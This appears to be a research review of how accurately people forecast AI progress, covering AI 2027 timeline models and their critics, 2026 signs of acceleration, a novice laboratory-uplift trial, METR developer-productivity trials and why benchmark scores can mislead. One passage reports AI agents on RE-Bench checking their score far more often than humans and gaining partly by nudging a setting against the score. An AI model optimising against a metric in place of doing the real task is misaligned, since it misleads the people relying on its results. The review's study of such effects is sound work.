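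But the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and because they thought people would intervene. Doubling the world's energy use in a year would require building power stations and the machines that consume the power, and faster research alone doesn't build them. To support their answers on energy, the experts need an argument about construction as well as one about intelligence. On the other hand, superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which gives a probability of almost zero for any unprecedented event, including AGI itself.

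### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

The forecasters in the pilot forecast an acceleration directly from a RE-Bench score. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic divided a similar forecast into parts. Their work supports *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer, using 5% of its compute. Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date at which AI saturates RE-Bench, which they defined as a score of 1.5. A curve fitted to past scores gave a date of 2026. They then listed what such a system might still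 be unable to do and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provided a third set of estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
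| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The projects that AI companies actually work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each of these medians has a wide range around it. Lifland's 80% range for work without tests runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation with correlated draws, so a run in which one gap takes a long time to close tends to have other slow gaps too.

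The total is then converted into calendar time, on the assumption that AI speeds up research as the gaps close. Suppose the pace rises exponentially from 1 to v times that of 2024 over the course of the work. A total of G months at the old pace then takes

G × (1 − 1/v) / ln v

months. With Lifland's 42.5 months and an invented final pace of 5, the answer is about 21 months, half as long.

Lifland's median was December 2028 after a few more adjustments, such as one for companies having better models in-house than they have released. His 80% range ran from December 2025 to past 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

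Lifland and FutureSearch had used the same range of dates for saturating RE-Bench. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch treats that range as roughly agreed and argues that a system with such a score might still be very far from a superhuman coder. As in the hacking workshop, people accepted the same score but disagreed about how capable a system with that score would be.

Their largest disagreement was over work without tests. On RE-Bench, an AI agent can check its score at any time, and FutureSearch noted that agents had done so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Some of the agents' success came from repeatedly adjusting a setting slightly and checking the score, but engineers in a company don't get scores that often.

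Later evidence suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can manage easy-to-check programming tasks about 20 times as long as those it can manage on METR's general set. Its author had expected a factor of four. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that task length doubled every four and a half months. At that rate, a factor of 20 equals about 19 months of progress, and a factor of four equals 9 months. The comparison is rough because METR's set is not the same as work without any tests.

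### The critics and the reply

A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecast's code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objected that the model's structure has little justification and that its makers hardly checked it against past data.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling in the length of task AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.645 months, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point. When somebody started the model at tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

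Lifland and Jurkovic expected the doublings to get faster because a person who can do a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may take more. titotal doubts this, especially for language models, because there are far more tutorials and examples to learn from for short tasks than for long ones, but neither side had much data.

The pattern matters most in a simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside benchmarks and gaps. The simpler model only extends the trend in task length. In benchmarks and gaps, the pattern affects one row of the table, though that row is the largest for both Lifland and Jurkovic.

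*Comments on AI 2027* raises a basic objection to the method, which is that people are bad at saying which abilities a job requires, so they find new gaps once AI has crossed the ones on the list. A reply there argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general intelligence, but grants that people once thought the same of chess as they now do of coding. The row for anything overlooked is meant to cover such gaps, but there can be no evidence for its value, and FutureSearch's figure is almost five times Jurkovic's.

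Lifland checked titotal's article for errors and accepted some of the criticisms. He had already revised the model in May 2025 after comments from another reader, adding uncertainty about the 10% and making research yield less as it gets harder. These changes moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. He still called the model the "least bad" one available, and argued that publishing a flawed model lets others see where a forecast comes from and improve it. titotal wants a model to have strong reasons behind it, or to fit past data well, before people use it to make decisions.

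Both have a point, because they have different uses in mind. The table is useful for showing that FutureSearch and Jurkovic disagree about tests but hardly at all about linked projects. It is less useful for getting a date, because that means adding up seven guesses and dividing the total by another guess.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders a new way to judge the pace of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since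 then, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than it had from 2022 until then.

The pilot's question used a different measure and a different starting pace, so this result can't be compared directly with a threefold acceleration, though it looks much larger. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved before 2026, so any recovery would look fast by comparison. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training. The test data are also a small sample of OpenAI's own code.

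The loss curve also doesn't show that AI did the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research all at once. The pilot's question would count this catch-up towards the acceleration because it covers only how much effective compute grows, so the answer could be "yes" even if AI had automated nothing.

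METR had good reason not to define effective compute by loss alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own curve, notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with public weights, newer models are more capable than older ones with the same loss, and that this improvement is about half as fast as that of the best such models.

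METR has also directly estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR puts the pace at about twice that of the past, considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and thinks AI probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. They translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, such a pace had less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

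The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, disputes the cause of the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which could be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found a speed-up on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up is real but won't cause further speed-ups in the way that Lifland and colleagues expect.

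The superforecasters' 8% probability of a threefold acceleration now looks too low. A year at twice the old pace followed by one at four times would be enough, and there is time for that before 2029. The forecasts that assumed AI would succeed at month-long projects are harder to grade, because someone has to establish whether it has. The few good benchmarks of AI research that include human results stop at 8 or 40 hours of work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that such abilities are getting harder to measure. This evidence doesn't bear on the disagreement about energy and disasters, which concerns the effects of a larger acceleration than METR estimates today.

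Recent developments favour the early dates from the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland's revision of May 2025 made the model more realistic but seems to have made its median less accurate. By April 2026 the forecasters were moving back towards earlier dates, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. But even if a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, that wouldn't show that the table was right. Tests and vague instructions could turn out to be a much larger obstacle than Lifland thought, and long projects a much smaller one, without changing the total. Checking the method would require knowing when each gap was closed.

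The forecasters' later model replaced RE-Bench with the length of task that AI can do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what length would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This removes a large part of the inference gap, because uplift is already an effect on real work. However, the figures come largely from reports by the companies' own staff, which the forecasters warn may be too high.

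## How accurate were the forecasts that could be checked?

In 2025 the organisers of two randomised trials asked people to predict the results before anyone knew them. These forecasts come closest to testing whether people can predict a model's practical effect from its known abilities, because the models were already on sale and many of their test scores were public.

### Beginners in a laboratory

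By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) points out that it was still unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

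The researchers recruited 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled the steps of making a virus, though the one they made was harmless. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

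The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. Hong and her colleagues had also assumed success rates when they planned the trial.

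| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumed by the planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance could explain the forecasters' error for the group without AI, but not for the group with AI. If each of the 76 participants without AI had really had the forecast 12% chance of success, five or fewer would have succeeded in about 9% of such trials. If each of the 77 participants with AI had had the forecast 27% chance, four or fewer would have succeeded in about one in a million trials.

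It is less clear how wrong the forecasters were about AI's contribution. So few participants finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside that interval. The models also seem to have helped with parts of the work. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

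The virologists did worst on the success rates, but their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' factor of two. The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to complete the core tasks with only the internet, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how often it goes wrong at first.

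The differences between the groups may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists. The institute's tests found no statistically significant differences, although the superforecasters' medians stayed the lowest and the virologists' the highest in more than three-quarters of its simulated resamples. Although the trial's planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, their assumption for the AI group was further off than the outsiders' median forecast.

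### Bad advice and clumsy hands

Participants without AI made the same mistake as the forecasters. Between the second week and the eighth, they became more convinced that a language model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This suggests that beginners needed to see how things are done, because that is hard to learn from text.

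Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason when they and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations and notebooks. One of the core tasks began with planning that a person could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. However, many of them had asked for several options, and only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41% of them but only 21% of the 56. The models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of the mistakes.

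A forecaster who expected a low success rate because laboratory skills are hard to put into words would therefore have been right partly for the wrong reason, and might now expect too little of newer models. Beginners can already gain a lot from AI on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that people who spent up to 13 hours on biological problems at a computer did substantially better with language models than with the internet alone.

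### What the result did to estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters had lowered theirs.

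It was reasonable for forecasters to change their risk estimates only slightly, even though the trial's results greatly surprised them. The trial provided a laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and many of the people who could cause an outbreak are not beginners. Several forecasters may also have expected later models to do better.

The forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

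These figures are odd beside the earlier virology survey, in which the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on a written test. The gap between 1.3% and 1.5% means little, because different people answered the two surveys and the outbreak questions differed slightly. But one group seems to have found a test score about as alarming as the other found beginners succeeding in a real laboratory half of the time. By the time of the trial, o3 had already matched the top team, yet participants who could use it completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. The 1.5% could still be right if the danger comes mainly from trained biologists, whom the trial didn't test.

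### Programmers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, studied much more experienced people. Its 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

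METR gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and paid them according to how close their predictions came. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39%, the machine-learning experts expected 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

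After the trial, the programmers mistakenly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had also been wrong beforehand about whether AI would shorten their tasks, although they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Earlier experiments may have misled the experts. In one, programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but they were building a very simple web server. That task is self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many examples of it. METR's programmers were changing projects that averaged over a million lines of code, which they knew well and for which the models lacked the same context. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the models' output. Becker and colleagues warn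 that AI might still speed up people who are starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report that some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

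METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The true saving was probably larger, because the missing tasks are those where people expected AI to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. That is still well short of what the economists had expected from older models.

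A more recent experiment avoids the problem by giving everybody a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. But if replacing one model with its successor can make that much difference, a forecast of "how much AI helps" needs to include a date and the name of a model.

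### Scores and effects in the same survey

The trials test forecasts about known models. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested one group's forecasts of both future benchmark scores and wider effects. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what five benchmark scores and several other measures would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with what happened. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and each question received 111 to 149 valid ranges.

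| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
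| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On average, 81% of the respondents' ranges for the five benchmark scores contained the right answer, close to the 80% they were aiming for. For revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. Their score forecasts were roughly right, yet they expected half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. This is the best evidence from any survey that the hard part is predicting effects from scores, although it covers only two effects.

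Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model's reported FrontierMath score was about 24%, compared with 2% for its predecessors. The median forecast was about 30% below the final figure among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

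Epoch AI guesses at two causes of the low forecasts on Cybench, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some respondents noted the difficulty of the exercises and did not extend the trend in past scores. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny, so part of their error was in predicting how companies would behave.

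The revenue question also gave respondents a starting figure that was too low. Its $4.7 billion total included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a correct starting figure would have removed only a small part of the error. The rest arose because respondents did not foresee that revenue would grow about 4.8-fold in a year, even though half of them expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

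The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the level of danger it assigned to its models. The median respondent gave 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised the level in all three areas. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI concludes from the weapons question that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. It thinks this fits a study from earlier in 2025 in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated that help. Epoch AI seems to mean the virology survey, in which people underestimated a test score. Neither that score nor OpenAI's decision to raise a danger level measures how much AI helps non-experts. The trial that measured it that summer found that AI helped less than people expected.

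### Forecasters who expected less

Most other groups did not share the AI Digest respondents' enthusiasm, and they forecast benchmark scores less accurately. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

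| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups made the opposite error about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So neither group was simply pessimistic about technology. A benchmark score can rise as soon as a company releases a better model, without the factory construction that cheap hydrogen requires.

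Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Assuming no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have been a very poor way to forecast AI scores.

The LEAP panel began three years later, when it was clear how quickly language models were improving, but its members still underestimated progress. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey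 closed.

That leap looks more dramatic than it was because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so they were off by five years because a model solved three more problems than that.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, graded his own and other people's forecasts over 18 months. In August 2025 he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, who had answered months earlier with less information, were nearly right about 2025,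 so the choice of forecasters made more difference than several extra months of evidence.

Todd attributes part of his error to expecting scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points. When scores are low, a better model often multiplies them, so an improvement that raises one score from 2% to 4% would raise another from 10% to 20%, where he had expected about 12%. Scores rise slowly again near the top of a test. He also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often forecast a figure halfway between the faster trend and the old one.

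Advances in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the prize problems the month before. The computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

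Use and revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Most forecasters thought workers would be using AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the only group that had been mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

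Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This was an easy forecast, because national economies seldom change much in 18 months. We can't tell from it whether the same people know how a system with a much higher score would affect jobs.

### Does any pattern hold?

One possible rule is that people underestimate how well AI will score and overestimate how useful it will be. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect rapid change, but more useful only at the rate predicted by sceptics. The two trials, the tournament and LEAP fit this rule, but revenue and the use of AI at work do not.

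Revenue could grow quickly even if AI helped less than people think. The programmers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down, and people with that belief will keep paying for it. But this is unlikely to explain all of the growth. The programmers who later refused to give up AI for even half of their tasks had more practice and better tools, and they were probably right that it now saved them time.

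Only two trials support a narrower rule, that people overestimate how much AI helps a particular person with a particular task, and both used models from the first eight months of 2025. The overestimates may also have a cause unrelated to AI. Hong and her colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of many kinds of social science treatments. Researchers seldom run a large trial unless they expect to find an effect, and forecasters may pick up that expectation from the question.

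Forecasters who do well on one kind of question may do poorly on another. The superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial but the least accurate on AI scores in the tournament, and both times they gave lower figures than the specialists. Someone who knew nothing about laboratories but always guessed low would have had the same successes and failures. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so accuracy did not show whose estimates of those risks to believe.

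All these records contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. When reasoning models turned out better than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and hacking all rose together, so one correct or incorrect judgment about these models counted many times in a forecaster's record. This means a forecaster could get many questions right after expecting the improvement for a poor reason.

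Another difference is that forecasters in the trials judged what AI could do for people at that moment, while those in the surveys judged how far it would advance over the next year or more. Someone can easily overrate what AI can do now and underrate how fast it is improving, which makes their forecasts too high at first and too low later. This may be about to happen with the laboratory trial. After learning its results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is between five and six people, compared with the four who succeeded in 2025 using models that often gave them the wrong advice.

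## Why can a true score lead to a wrong forecast?

OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a written test, but access to it and similar models didn't help more beginners finish the laboratory trial's core tasks. Anyone who relied on the test score to predict a large benefit would have been wrong, even though the score was accurate.

### Different ways to reach the same score

Developers can raise a score in ways that do little for a model's wider ability. One is contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into the model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of a small model trained on different data. One copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the full contents of those benchmarks repeated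 three times, averaged 53.3%. On one of the benchmarks, Minerva Math, the contaminated copy scored 44.5%, while a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

Contamination can be accidental, because many developers train their models on the public software projects that SWE-bench draws on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) identifies contaminated tasks and recalculates the scores of ten leading entries without them. The scores fall by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that take one to four hours, all ten fall by more than 20%, while on shorter tasks they fall by less than 10%. Memorised answers therefore seem to help most on the hard tasks, which also impress forecasters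 most.

A model can also fit a test too closely without having seen the answers. *Measuring what Matters* points out that when many developers work on one benchmark for years, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Researchers can look for this overfitting by altering the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score falls from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Overfitting could explain these drops, or the altered tasks may simply be a little harder. Both models still solve most of the altered tasks, so most of their success didn't depend on knowing the exact task.

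Developers can also raise a score by using more computing power. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied a leaderboard that lists many models several times, once for each setting of how much computing the model uses per answer. If a model reaches 90% only at a setting that costs $500 a task, no company will use it for work that a programmer does for $100.

Suppose that a new programming model is either broad, meaning it can do most of a programmer's work, or narrow, meaning it is good mainly at tasks like those in the test. A forecaster thinks companies will halve their hiring of new programmers with a probability of 50% if the model is broad and 10% if it is narrow. (All these numbers are invented.) If S is a score of 90%, her forecast should be

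0.50 × P(broad|S) + 0.10 × P(narrow|S)

Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two kinds:

odds after seeing S = odds before × P(S|broad) / P(S|narrow)

Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the model is broad, and thinks a broad model has an 80% chance of reaching the score and a narrow one 40%. The score doubles the odds to 2 to 3. She then puts the chance that the model is broad at 40%, so her forecast is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 26%. The table shows how the forecast changes with the starting odds and the narrow model's chance of reaching the score.

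| Narrow model's chance of reaching 90% | Score multiplies the odds by | Forecast from odds of 1 to 3 | Forecast from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 2 | 26% | 37% |
| 10% | 8 | 39% | 46% |

If the answers have leaked so widely that a narrow model is as likely to reach 90% as a broad one, the score is no evidence of which kind the model is and shouldn't change the forecast. Two people can also give forecasts 11 percentage points apart even when they agree about the score and about what each kind of model would do. The two groups in the hacking workshop may have differed in this way.

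### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a broad model's score may measure something other than useful work. Passing SWE-bench's automatic tests would not be enough in a real project, because maintainers decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

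Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted for 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

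METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability to do better. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise, and better instructions might have fixed much of the bad style. Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, programmers often write them to check one particular change. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found them in only one of 27 tasks.

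A forecaster could correct for a constant gap of 24 points, but the gap may be growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. That evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a large margin of error, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

Few benchmarks have had a check of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the test measured what its makers intended, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Makers often used questions that were already available. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to multiply, so a good result doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones. The review stops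 at 2024 and leaves out many tests published by companies, some of which may be better.

### What scores do tell us

Scores are still useful despite these problems, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so models' ranks on one benchmark typically account for about half of the variation in their ranks on another.

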